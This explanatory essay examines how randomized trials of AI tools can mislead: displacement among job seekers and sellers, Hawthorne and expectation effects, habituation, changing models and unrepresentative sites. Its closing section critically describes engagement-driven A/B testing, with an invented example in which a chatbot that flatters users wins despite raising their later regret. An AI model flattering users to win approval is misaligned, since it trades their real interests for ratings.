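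Defenders of the valuations reasonably reply that mood scales miss things people rightly value. The people who left Facebook also knew less about the news. Someone can sensibly want to follow her town's politics or see pictures of her cousin's baby without expecting either to raise her average mood. The reply is stronger for chatbots than for Facebook, because people use chatbots largely to get things done. In the American survey, 83% used them to look for information and 54% for writing. A woman who uses one to understand a letter from her landlord may save an afternoon and some money, but rate her cheerfulness two weeks later the same as she would have without it.

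The Facebook experiment also gives some evidence on whether people had misjudged their own interests. After the month, the researchers asked again how much people would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for another four weeks. Those who had left asked for less than the control group, but by about 14% at most. If Facebook had merely been a bad habit, one might expect a month without it to lower the price much further. Yet these people still wanted a substantial payment to continue, even though they had felt a little better without Facebook. They may have known what they were giving up, or a month may be too short to lose a habit.

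The well-being result also comes only from people who would leave Facebook for less than $102. It excludes those who valued Facebook most, who may have had more to lose. A $100 offer to stop using chatbots would likewise attract most users, but few of those whose answers make up most of the $172 billion.

In a similar experiment on chatbots, researchers would pay a random group of willing users to stop using them for a month, measure their mood, knowledge and productivity, and then ask again how much they would have to be paid to stop. A large fall in that amount would suggest that people had been overvaluing the tools. If the amount stayed high while mood improved, people's preferences would still conflict with how they felt.

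## Effects on people outside the treated group

The amount people would want to be paid to give up chatbots may partly reflect an advantage over other people. If a chatbot helps a woman get a job, the amount she would want includes the job's value to her, but not the loss to the applicant who would otherwise have got it. A randomized trial can also miss this loss, or even count it as a benefit.

The usual analysis of a trial assumes that each person's outcome depends only on her own treatment. If $z_j$ is 1 when person $j$ has the AI and 0 when he doesn't, the assumption is

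$$Y_i(z_1, z_2, \dots, z_N) = Y_i(z_i).$$

Statisticians call this *no interference*. It is the main part of what they call the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.

*Contamination* violates the assumption when people in the control group get some of the benefit. Suppose an AI raises office clerks' accuracy from 60% to 70%, and colleagues without it copy their templates and reach 64%. Researchers would measure a benefit of 6 points instead of 10. Something similar may have happened in the Kenyan clinics, where officers with and without AI Consult worked side by side. It may also have happened in the Sichuan hospital, if physicians who heard the chatbot's warnings from some patients became more cautious with all of them. Assigning whole offices or clinics to one group or the other usually reduces the problem.

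*Displacement* violates the assumption when treated people gain at the control group's expense. It makes an AI look better than it is.

### Forty jobs for a hundred applicants

Suppose 100 people apply for 40 jobs, and researchers give a random half of them an AI that improves their applications. Employers hire 25 of the 50 people with the AI (50%) and 15 of the 50 without it (30%). The researchers would report that AI raises the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points. But employers would have filled the same 40 jobs if nobody had the AI, and everyone would have had a 40% chance. The people with the AI gained 10 points and the others lost 10. The 20-point difference adds the loss to the gain, and a larger trial would estimate it more precisely without correcting this error.

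Let $G_t$ be the average change for treated people and $G_c$ the average change for the control group, both compared with a world in which nobody has the AI. If a share $\pi$ of people has it, then

$$\text{trial's estimate} = G_t - G_c, \qquad \text{average effect on everyone} = \pi G_t + (1-\pi)\, G_c.$$

With half of the people treated, the two examples come out as follows:

| | Change with AI | Change for controls | Trial's estimate | Average effect on everyone |
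|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who copy colleagues | +10 | +4 | 6 | +7 |
| Applicants for 40 jobs | +10 | −10 | 20 | 0 |

The 20 points do measure how much better an applicant's chances are with the AI than without it when half of her rivals have it, so she would be right to use it. But if all 100 applicants use it, each has a 40% chance again, and they may all be paying for a subscription.

The number of jobs isn't fixed. Better applications might help employers fill posts that would have stayed empty, or lead them to create new ones. Standard economic models of job search predict that enough new jobs will appear to absorb people who search harder. Other models predict that jobs will remain scarce, especially in a recession. We can't determine from an ordinary trial which prediction is right.

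### Randomizing the share of people treated

To measure displacement, researchers can randomize twice. They first draw lots to decide what share of people in each market gets the treatment, and then draw lots among the people in that market. The best-known example is a French experiment on job counseling by Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*

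The program was for young people with at least two years of higher education who had been out of work for six months or more. A private agency gave each of them a caseworker, who met them about once a week and looked for suitable jobs. Crépon and colleagues divided 235 local areas into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered counseling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

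The areas with no offers made the difference. Job seekers there had no competitors from the program, so their results stand in for what would have happened without it. Eight months later, the researchers asked people who had been out of work at the start whether they had a long-term job, meaning a permanent contract or one of at least six months:

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
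|---|---|---|
| Offered counseling, against others in the same areas | +2.5 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Not offered it in program areas, against people in areas without the program | −2.1 | −4.6 to 0.4 |
| Offered counseling, against people in areas without the program | +0.3 | −1.9 to 2.5 |

The figures don't quite add up because of rounding. A conventional trial would have measured only the 2.5-point gain in the top row. The other rows suggest that most of this gain came from the control group doing worse, although the evidence for their 2.1-point loss is not strong by itself. After a year the program had no effect on employment, so it seems to have helped some people find work a little sooner while others waited longer.

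In areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, people offered counseling did 6.6 points better than neighbors without an offer. But those neighbors did 7.7 points worse than people in areas without the program, so even people offered counseling ended up no better off. A conventional trial would still have shown the program working best in these areas, because the gap elsewhere was 1.5 points.

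Displacement also complicates the effect on people who used the program. Only about 43% of the unemployed people with an offer took it up. The usual division by the share who accepted doesn't work here, because the others faced the same extra competition as everyone in the area. If they lost 2.1 points, and people who took up counseling gained 3.6 as Crépon and colleagues estimate, the average effect of an offer is

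$$0.43 \times 3.6 - 0.57 \times 2.1 \approx 0.4,$$

close to the 0.3 in the table. Dividing 0.3 by 0.43 would have given a gain of only 0.7 points for participants, about a fifth of the estimated 3.6.

The program may have reduced the total number of people in long-term jobs. For every 1,000 people who took part, Crépon and colleagues calculate that 36 found long-term jobs because of the program, while 48 of about 2,300 others in the same areas failed to find one because of it. They warn against taking the net loss too seriously, since the data are also compatible with no loss. If they had only compared participants with others in the same areas, they would have estimated a gain of 57 jobs per 1,000 participants.

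The experiment couldn't show whether displacement grew with the share of people counseled, as one would expect. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of graduates counseled from 25% to 75% added counseling for fewer than one in ten young job seekers. Some of the displaced workers may also have been older or less educated, and the researchers had no data on them. Still, most research on such programs compares people within the same communities, as J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* points out, so this experiment is a much better guide to displacement.

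### When good cover letters become cheap

AI help with job applications raises the same problem, but the main studies did not randomize the share of applicants who got help. In the largest trial, run in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT's release, an online marketplace for freelance work gave a random half of 480,948 new job seekers a tool that pointed out mistakes in their profiles, which serve as résumés. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) report in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* that those with the tool were 8% more likely to get hired (interval 3% to 13%).

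Employers didn't seem to regret their choices. On average, they rated hired workers who had the tool 8.84 out of 10 and those who didn't 8.835. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that good writing mostly makes it easier to see what an applicant can do, so correcting applicants' writing helps employers too.

Van Inwegen and colleagues say they can't measure whether the extra hires crowded out other workers, but they expect the effect to be small because newcomers compete with established freelancers. This would make the trial's estimate of an 8% increase in hires more accurate, since the control group would lose little. But it wouldn't make the total loss small. If 100 newcomers each take a job that one of 50,000 established freelancers would have got, the average freelancer loses very little, but established freelancers as a group lose 100 jobs. A trial with an unaffected control group can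 therefore accurately measure the benefit to its users without showing whether there was an overall gain. Van Inwegen and colleagues add that such a shift might even be welcome, because newcomers find it hard to get started.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, employers could infer a worker's ability from how closely the application letter fitted the job, because abler workers found tailored letters easier to write and put more effort into them. A letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

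To estimate the effect of this, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5% and hires per job posted fell by 1.5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired less able workers but paid them less. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on letters.

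In the example with 40 jobs, the gains and losses cancel out, but in this simulation the total falls by about 1% because the letters had been helping employers choose. Each worker may still be right to use the AI, since a plain letter won't win the job against fifty polished ones.

The simulation is an extreme case, because real letters still carry some information and employers can look for other signs of ability. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines Freelancer.com's introduction of an AI letter writer in April 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use it. Their chance of hearing back from an employer rose by 5.2% relative to other workers, though this estimate isn't robust. The average job had about 51 applicants, and workers with the tool competed against those without it, so some of the 5.2% may come from a drop in the other workers' chances.

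There is direct evidence that the tool affected people who didn't use it. After its launch, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers could not see who had used AI, so workers who tailored their own letters benefited much less from the effort. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and may account for part of the decline.

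Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. Reputation is a poor replacement if Galdin and Silbert are right that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on it also favors established workers, so the newcomers whom better writing helped in 2021 may lose when everyone writes well.

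Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in wages by September 2023. They rightly regard this as preliminary, since a 1.5% fall in hiring would be hard to detect and only 17% of letters came from the tool. But there is no sign that AI letters created jobs, so applicants as a group most likely gained little or nothing.

### Sales that another shop might have made

Companies that use AI to sell things also compete with each other. The seven online retail experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* took place on a large international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. Five of them measured sales:

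| What the AI did | What the control group had | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Added product descriptions | Human descriptions, often very short | +2.1% |
| Wrote marketing messages | Messages by staff | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Rewrote titles of Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

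The 16.3% increase in sales is mainly the effect of having a person or a chatbot available to answer questions. Compared with human agents, the chatbot raised sales by 3.7%, with an interval from about a 6% decrease to a 14% increase.

Contamination was probably not a serious problem. The researchers calculate that treated buyers were less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers, too few to change what other shoppers saw. Most of the experiments also randomized shoppers and measured each one's total spending on the platform, so if better search results led someone to buy a lamp from one seller instead of another, the purchase did not count as a gain.

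The measured gain included purchases that shoppers would otherwise have made on a different website or at a later date, and the researchers had no data on either. They checked whether shoppers bought less elsewhere on the same platform and found no significant effect, though they couldn't publish the figures because the company considers them sensitive. This is decent evidence that the platform's gain was real, but it doesn't show how much of that gain came from competitors.

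A shopper gains less than the price of her purchase, even when the sale is completely new. If she pays $20 for a lamp worth $23 to her and would otherwise have bought nothing, she gains $3. If she would otherwise have bought another shop's lamp, worth $22 to her, for the same price, she gains only $1. The platform would record a $20 sale in both cases. The researchers estimate that four of the AI tools together add about $5 a year in sales per shopper, so each shopper's benefit is probably much less than that.

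Shoppers seem to have benefited somewhat. Returns fell by 3.9% among people who saw the AI's product descriptions and by 11.4% in the group that got AI marketing messages, and they didn't rise significantly in any of the experiments. If the AI had led people to buy things they didn't want, returns would probably have risen, although people often don't bother to send back cheap items. The search tool also led people to look at slightly fewer products before buying, which saved them time regardless of which seller they bought from.

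One of the two remaining experiments involved an obvious transfer of money from shoppers to sellers. When a shopper asks her bank to reverse a payment, the seller can dispute the claim. An AI that wrote the sellers' defenses raised their success rate by 15%, and each extra success let a seller keep money that a shopper had asked to get back. That is an improvement if the shopper's claim was false, but the company's figures don't show how many claims were false.

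If rival shops all adopt similar tools, the sales they take from each other will largely cancel out, but better searches and clearer descriptions will still help shoppers. A platform could test part of this by giving an AI tool to a larger share of sellers in some product categories than in others. If total sales, and not just the treated sellers' share, rose in the categories where more sellers had the tool, it would be doing more than moving customers from one seller to another.

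### Benefits that reach other people

Spillovers can also cause a trial to underestimate an AI's benefits. In Sierra Leone, some teachers said they had learned mathematics from Gemini. If they also taught classes in the control group, those pupils would have learned more too, which would have reduced the measured difference between the groups. The teachers may also explain fractions better for years to pupils who never use Gemini.

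Lower prices are harder to detect. Suppose an AI cuts a translation agency's costs, and the agency lowers its price for a job from $100 to $80. Its rivals have to match that price to keep their customers. A trial comparing the two sets of customers would find no difference, because both now pay $80. The rivals' customers each save $20, but that money comes out of the rivals' profits or their staff's wages unless the rivals cut their costs too. Some of the profit that weaker business owners in Kenya lost may also have gone to their customers, since the owners with the AI were more likely to mention discounts.

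AI can also enable trades that would not otherwise have happened. Fortune (2026) cites research from about a decade ago which found that an early AI tool for translating eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. Buyers and exporters benefited from those sales, though sellers in the buyers' own countries may have lost sales.

### What worker trials cannot say about total employment

In the call-center rollout described earlier, an assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15%. If customers bring the same number of problems as before, the company needs only $1/1.15 \approx 87\%$ of its agents. But support also becomes cheaper, so businesses may offer more of it. Suppose labor is the only cost and the whole saving goes to the businesses that buy support. Economists describe their response with the *elasticity of demand*, $\varepsilon$, roughly the percentage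 by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is constant, employment changes by a factor of

$$1.15^{\,\varepsilon - 1}.$$

If a 15% productivity gain lowers prices proportionally, employment falls by 7% when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rises by 15% when it is 2. A trial of individual workers can measure the productivity gain but not the elasticity, so its result is compatible with either fewer jobs or more.

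Employment statistics cover the whole industry but have no control group. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found that the number of call-center workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no year-on-year declines from 2009 until then. Half of the call-center workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

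The evidence for blaming AI is mainly the timing and a comparison with other work. In middle-income countries, call-center employment grew in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has kept growing. This comparison, a form of difference-in-differences, makes a general economic slump an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out other changes specific to call centers, such as apps that let customers change a booking themselves, or companies correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. The companies' own plans don't separate the causes either. Revelio Labs reports that TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a program that combines AI with other cost cuts.

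The 5.3% fall in employment is not an estimate of AI's effect, even if AI is the main cause, because employment might also have changed without AI. If it would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it is now about 10% below where it would have been. If it would have fallen by 5% anyway, AI has made almost no difference.

The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes call centers and other business services, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This doesn't contradict the global decline, which began in high-income countries, because some of the work may have moved to the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that labor becomes easier to trade across countries when AI removes language barriers.

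In the last of the retail experiments, the platform gave English-speaking agents in the Philippines an AI that translated their customer chats in real time, and customer satisfaction rose by 5.2%. Hiring native speakers in each market would have cost about three times as much. AI of this kind could protect jobs in the Philippines while eliminating jobs for native speakers in other countries, and a trial that measures only customer satisfaction would not detect either effect.

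A large operator could introduce AI at randomly chosen sites and count how many people each site employs two years later. This would be more informative than comparing individual agents, but it could still mislead if the sites with AI won contracts from other call centers, because jobs that had only moved would look like new ones.

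## Hawthorne effects, novelty and results that do not carry over

Taking part in a trial can change how people behave even if the treatment does nothing. Researchers usually call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago that made telephone equipment. From 1924 to 1927, engineers there varied the lighting to see whether women who assembled relays and wound coils worked faster in brighter rooms. According to popular accounts, output rose after every change, even when the room got dimmer, because the women were responding to the attention rather than the light.

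Nobody had properly analyzed the data from the original lighting experiments at the Hawthorne plant, and most scholars thought the data no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and concluded that the famous pattern, in which output rose whenever the lighting changed, was "entirely fictional". The factory changed its lights on Sundays, so the workers first used each new setting on a Monday. Output was higher on those Mondays than on the Saturdays before, but it rose just as much when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturdays were always slow.

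Output at Hawthorne probably fell in the summer because business was slow, not because the experiments had stopped. In the first year, output in all three rooms under study rose to about 10% above its starting level and fell back when the experiments stopped for the summer, much as the Hawthorne legend would predict. In the second year, only one room was still in the experiment, but output also rose in the other two, and it fell in all three the following summer.

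Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. Output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them, but this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. They also reasoned that workers reacting to the experiment would respond more to the lamps, which the engineers controlled, than to sunlight. Output tended to follow this pattern, but an increase of one standard deviation in lamplight raised it by less than 1%.

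The Hawthorne data therefore give little reason to assume that being studied transforms people's behavior, though it could still distort a particular trial. The name also covers several different effects, which bias trials of AI in different ways:

| Effect | Usual bias | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| People behave differently because someone is watching | Little if both groups are watched equally; favors the AI if only its users are | Equal contact with both groups; records that exist anyway |
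| People guess what the researchers want | Favors the AI, mostly in questionnaires | Records, tests, blinded graders |
| People expect AI to help | Favors the AI in ratings, perhaps slightly in performance | An active or sham control |
| The tool is new | Favors the AI while the excitement lasts; counts against it while people are still learning | Longer follow-up, staggered starts |

### Watching one group or both

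Suppose an AI raises people's scores by $\tau$, and being watched adds $h_T$ in the AI group and $h_C$ in the control group. The difference between the groups is then

$$\tau + (h_T - h_C).$$

If researchers visit both groups equally and the visits raise everyone's score by 4 points, the increase cancels out when the groups are compared. If they visit only the AI group, a tool that adds 3 points will seem to add 7.

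In Sierra Leone, teachers in both groups got the same training, so the training couldn't produce a difference between them. But the monitors who looked after the tablets presumably spent more time with the Gemini classrooms. In their 33 guidelines for AI trials, Kelly and colleagues recommend that the two groups differ only in their access to AI, and warn against bundling it with extra training or a better interface. This is hard to do when the training is about the AI, because the control group can't practice on a tool it doesn't have. Researchers could give that group an equally long course on the tools it does have. If a school would always buy the training along with the software, it can reasonably test the two together, as long as it doesn't credit the AI with the whole result.

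The effects of being watched cancel out only if they are equally large with and without the AI. Suppose being watched raises control pupils' scores from 60 to 70, but raises the scores of pupils with the AI only from 80 to 85, because the hardest questions are beyond them. The trial will then find a benefit of 15 points, although the benefit in an ordinary classroom would be 20. But people may check an AI's suggestions more carefully when someone is watching, which would make the trial overstate the benefit of everyday use.

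Records collected without an observer present reduce both problems. Alibaba could use data that a shopping site collects anyway to measure how long chats lasted and how often customers came back.

### Pleasing the researchers

People given an AI tool can usually guess that the researchers hope it works, and may say that it does. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study of 252 physicians with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. 86.5% of the physicians thought they were spending less time on documentation, but their impressions had no overall association with the changes in their measured time. They may have been sincerely mistaken rather than polite, like the programmers who felt faster while working more slowly, but the measured time is better evidence in either case.

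Even good records can mislead if they cover only part of the job. Lobentanzer also describes a comparison of 99 clinicians in which one scribe cut documentation time by about 46 seconds per patient, but the clinicians spent more time on records after hours, apparently because some of the work had moved to the evening.

When people judge the results, the usual remedy is to hide which group each piece of work came from. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the order, and using graders who have no other role in the study. This guards against bias from the graders' hopes, but not against extra effort by participants who want the AI to succeed. Graders can also sometimes guess which group the work came from. In the first Kenyan clinic study, for example, the notes of officers with AI were noticeably longer than the others.

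### Sham AI

Researchers can measure the effect of expectations alone by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is none. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round, they were told it was just a mouse. In another, they were told that an AI was smoothing and speeding up its movements. In a third, they were told that the AI was also responding to their heart rate and perspiration through a sensor, which was fake.

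| | Ordinary mouse | "AI" mouse | "AI" mouse with sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0–100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |

The students expected to do much better with AI, but their performance and the workload they reported hardly changed. In interviews, some still described the first "AI" mouse as smoother or faster, and nobody suspected a trick. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

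In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) reported that a sham AI slightly improved performance. They attached electrodes to 64 people, asked them to identify letters that flashed on a screen, and told them that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress during half of the task. Only 27 of the 64 said afterward that they had fully believed this. Participants reacted in 604 milliseconds on average with the sham AI "on" and 611 with it "off", and they got 90.1% of the letters right instead of 89.4%. Some participants had been told that the AI made people worse at the task, but on average they too expected it to help.

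Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies may have been skewed in favor of AI systems. The experiment supports this only weakly for measured performance. The gain in speed was about 1%, while practice made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves. Kloft and colleagues put the difference at 0.12 standard deviations, and an ordinary paired test on the 58 people in that analysis would give a p-value of about 0.36. The effect is distinguishable from zero in their own model, which pools more than 22,000 individual responses. But it was no larger among people who said afterward that they had believed in the AI, which is odd if belief was the cause.

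Expectations have a much clearer influence on ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4, and described it accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, and those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.8. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of their work, scored by GPT-5 and checked against human ratings, depended on which model they used, not on how it was described.

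The descriptions did change how people worked. When inventing humorous acronyms, people whose model had been oversold submitted text closer to the model's own wording. High expectations may do more harm when mistakes have serious consequences. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* reports that people with high expectations of a sham technology took more risks.

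These experiments suggest that expectations are a serious problem for trials that measure satisfaction and a minor one for trials that measure exam scores or working time. Companionship trials are more exposed than most, because someone who expects a chatbot to cheer her up may say that it did. The experiments used only short sessions, so nobody knows how long the effect of expectations would last.

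### Why users usually know that they have AI

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that researchers often can't blind participants, because a chatbot is harder to fake than a pill. A fake pill can look exactly like a real one, but participants can recognize a fake chatbot from its first reply, and one that answered well would not be fake. The sham mouse avoided this problem only because its supposed AI was invisible.

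Partial blinding is sometimes possible. Researchers can compare two models without telling people which one they have, or use AI where people don't see it, as when software chooses the next exercise. Kelly and colleagues suggest giving the control group a placeholder with the same screen layout but the AI features disabled. People will still notice that they get no answers, but researchers won't mistake the effect of a cleaner layout for a benefit of the AI.

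Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers have to decide whether expectations are a distortion or part of realistic use. If a school wants to know whether offering a tutor raises scores, and pupils will be just as hopeful about it next year, the effect of their hope is part of the benefit, but a developer who wants to show that the tutor's explanations work shouldn't count that effect.

### Getting used to the advice

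A new tool can look better than it is because people are excited about it, or worse because they haven't learned to use it. Later they may accept its advice too readily (*automation bias*), start ignoring its warnings (*alert fatigue*), or learn when to trust it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that advise people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

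They propose separating the effect of getting advice for the first time from the effects of growing used to it and of losing it. Here is an invented example with four randomly chosen groups of doctors:

| AI in months 1–5? | AI in month 6? | Correct diagnoses in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 76% |
| Yes | No | 66% |

Let $Y(a,b)$ be the result in month 6, where $a$ is 1 if the doctors had the AI in the first five months and $b$ is 1 if they have it in the sixth. Wang and Baiocchi's effects are then

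$$\begin{aligned}
\text{immediate} &= Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) = +10,\\
\text{habituation} &= Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) = -4,\\
\text{skilling} &= Y(1,0) - Y(0,0) = -4.
\end{aligned}$$

A hospital that gave everyone the AI at the start would gain 6 points by month 6, the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial would have found a gain of 10 points. The skilling effect shows that doctors who lose the AI do worse than if they had never had it.

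A longer trial that switches the AI on for some of each doctor's patients and off for the rest can have the problem the Polish endoscopy researchers feared. If part-time use changes doctors as much as constant use, the trial would compare 76% with 66% and again show a difference of 10 percentage points.

Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times, in order to estimate all of these effects. Comparing new and experienced users in the same month separates the effect of experience from the effect of the time period, such as a busy winter. But splitting participants into more groups makes each estimate less precise. The method also assumes the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which is often untrue of chatbots.

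### Models that change during the trial

The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) counts AI trials in two registries where economists record their experiments. AI now features in nearly one in five newly registered trials, up from one in thirty less than four years ago. The planned AI trials last 11.3 months on average, long enough for the leading laboratories to release more than three generations of models. By the time researchers publish their results, the model they tested may no longer be available.

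A model can also change without a new name. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all users at once, as Google's mid-trial Gemini update presumably did in Sierra Leone, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If the update reaches only some users, the trial mixes different treatments.

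Providers could guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study, as several practitioners would like. A fixed version is the right choice for learning how one model affects people. But a school that subscribes to a chatbot will get every update, so a trial of the changing product may be more useful to the school.

A new model can benefit its users less than an older, weaker one did, because the control group's alternatives also improve. Suppose pupils with an AI tutor score 70 and those without it score 60. Two years later, a better tutor might bring its users to 75, while the other pupils reach 72 with free chatbots. The tutor's benefit would then have shrunk from 10 points to 3.

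### From willing schools to ordinary ones

Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners recruited people through partner organizations, social media or direct outreach. One expert studied law students because practicing lawyers were too expensive. Organizations that agree to host a trial tend to be interested in AI and able to run it. Penda, for instance, already kept electronic records, and a clinic with paper files couldn't have installed Penda's tool.

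Randomizing within such places gives a fair estimate for them alone. If a fifth of a country's schools volunteer and gain 0.20 SD, and the others would gain 0.05, the national average is

$$0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.08 \text{ SD}.$$

The bias can also run the other way, since keen schools may already teach well and have less to gain.

Poorer countries have less local evidence. CGD found that AI makes up a smaller share of registered trials there than in rich countries, though the share is rising just as steeply. The count is rough because it relies on keywords such as "machine learning", and because about a third of the AI entries don't list a country. AI trials are also less likely than other trials to involve a government (10.7% against 14.1%). CGD considers early government support important for any program meant to spread.

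The support that comes with a trial often disappears when a program expands. At Penda, officers with the AI resolved more red alerts than their colleagues only after coaching began, so a health ministry that bought the software alone might never see that improvement. Even in a trial, people may not use the tool they are given. Lobentanzer describes a trial of 238 physicians in which those assigned an AI scribe used it in only about a third of their visits.

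CGD recommends adding a third group that gets a version the government could afford, perhaps with a cheaper model, ordinary phones, and local officials in place of the researchers' staff. If only the full version works, the government finds out before spending its budget. CGD also suspects that the skill of the team running a program may matter more than which AI it uses, which a trial with one excellent team can't test.

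### How strict the standard of proof should be

Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioral sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. They therefore want new claims about the effects of AI to meet a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, though they would relax it for replications and very large trials.

By that standard, the gains in Sierra Leone (p of about 0.03) and Taipei (about 0.02) are only suggestive, which seems a fair description of both. But a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, and recruiting them may take long enough for another model to come out. A stricter threshold also doesn't solve the problems of willing schools or missing coaches. For a product that changes every few months, two modest trials in different places would usually be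 more useful than one very precise trial. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines makes studies better.

### What outlasts a model

The size of an effect depends on the model, the users and the alternatives, so estimates go out of date quickly. The reasons for the effect can hold for longer. In Tennessee, for example, pupils rarely wrote to Khanmigo even when they made mistakes. Improving the tutor wouldn't change this by itself, because pupils who don't open the chat won't see the improvement.

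Explanations that depend on a model's weaknesses are less likely to hold for later models. A newer chatbot could ask for the symptoms that people in the British medical experiment left out. Even low engagement might change if an AI tutor could speak up when it detected that a pupil was stuck. CGD cites voice as the kind of advance that makes earlier results hard to apply, and says researchers still lack good methods for designing trials whose lessons still apply when the model changes.

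The evidence for such explanations is also usually weaker than the evidence for the effect. Researchers randomize who gets the AI, but they tend to draw explanations from chat logs and comparisons they thought of afterward. It is better to randomize the suspected cause, as the NUMI trial did with its three-in-a-row rule.

Researchers could also give a weaker model to one group and a stronger one to another. Morabito and colleagues did this, and the quality of people's work rose steadily with the model's ability, so any effect size from tasks like theirs will soon be out of date. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people using any of three models did no better than the control group. Those models were all from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's models. If a much stronger model still made no difference to users, the obstacle would probably lie in how people use the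 advice, and the next release would be unlikely to remove it.

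## Whether AI companies should run these trials

AI companies already experiment on their users. Before releasing a new version of a chatbot, a company often gives it to a small random sample of users and compares them with people who still have the old one. Like a field experiment, this A/B test assigns people at random, and it can include far more people than any trial in a school or clinic. But companies mostly judge the result by whether people liked the replies and came back, neither of which shows whether anyone was better off.

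Meta tests the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for seven days at a time. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that seven of the eight models Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Engagement was the stated goal, and the team chose replies for further training using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes. The team also assessed safety and how well the characters followed instructions, but not whether users ended up happier or less lonely.

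### How an A/B test can pick the worse version

Suppose a company compares its current chatbot with one that praises users' ideas more. The numbers are invented:

| | Current version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated thumbs-up | 70% | 73% |
| Users who return within a week | 60% | 62% |
| Users who later regret a decision they discussed with it | 10% | 13% |

The company records only the first two rows, so it releases the flattering version. With 100,000 rated replies in each group, the standard error of the difference in ratings is about 0.2 percentage points, so there is no real doubt that people like this version better. With a larger test, the company would be more confident of that preference but would still release the wrong version.

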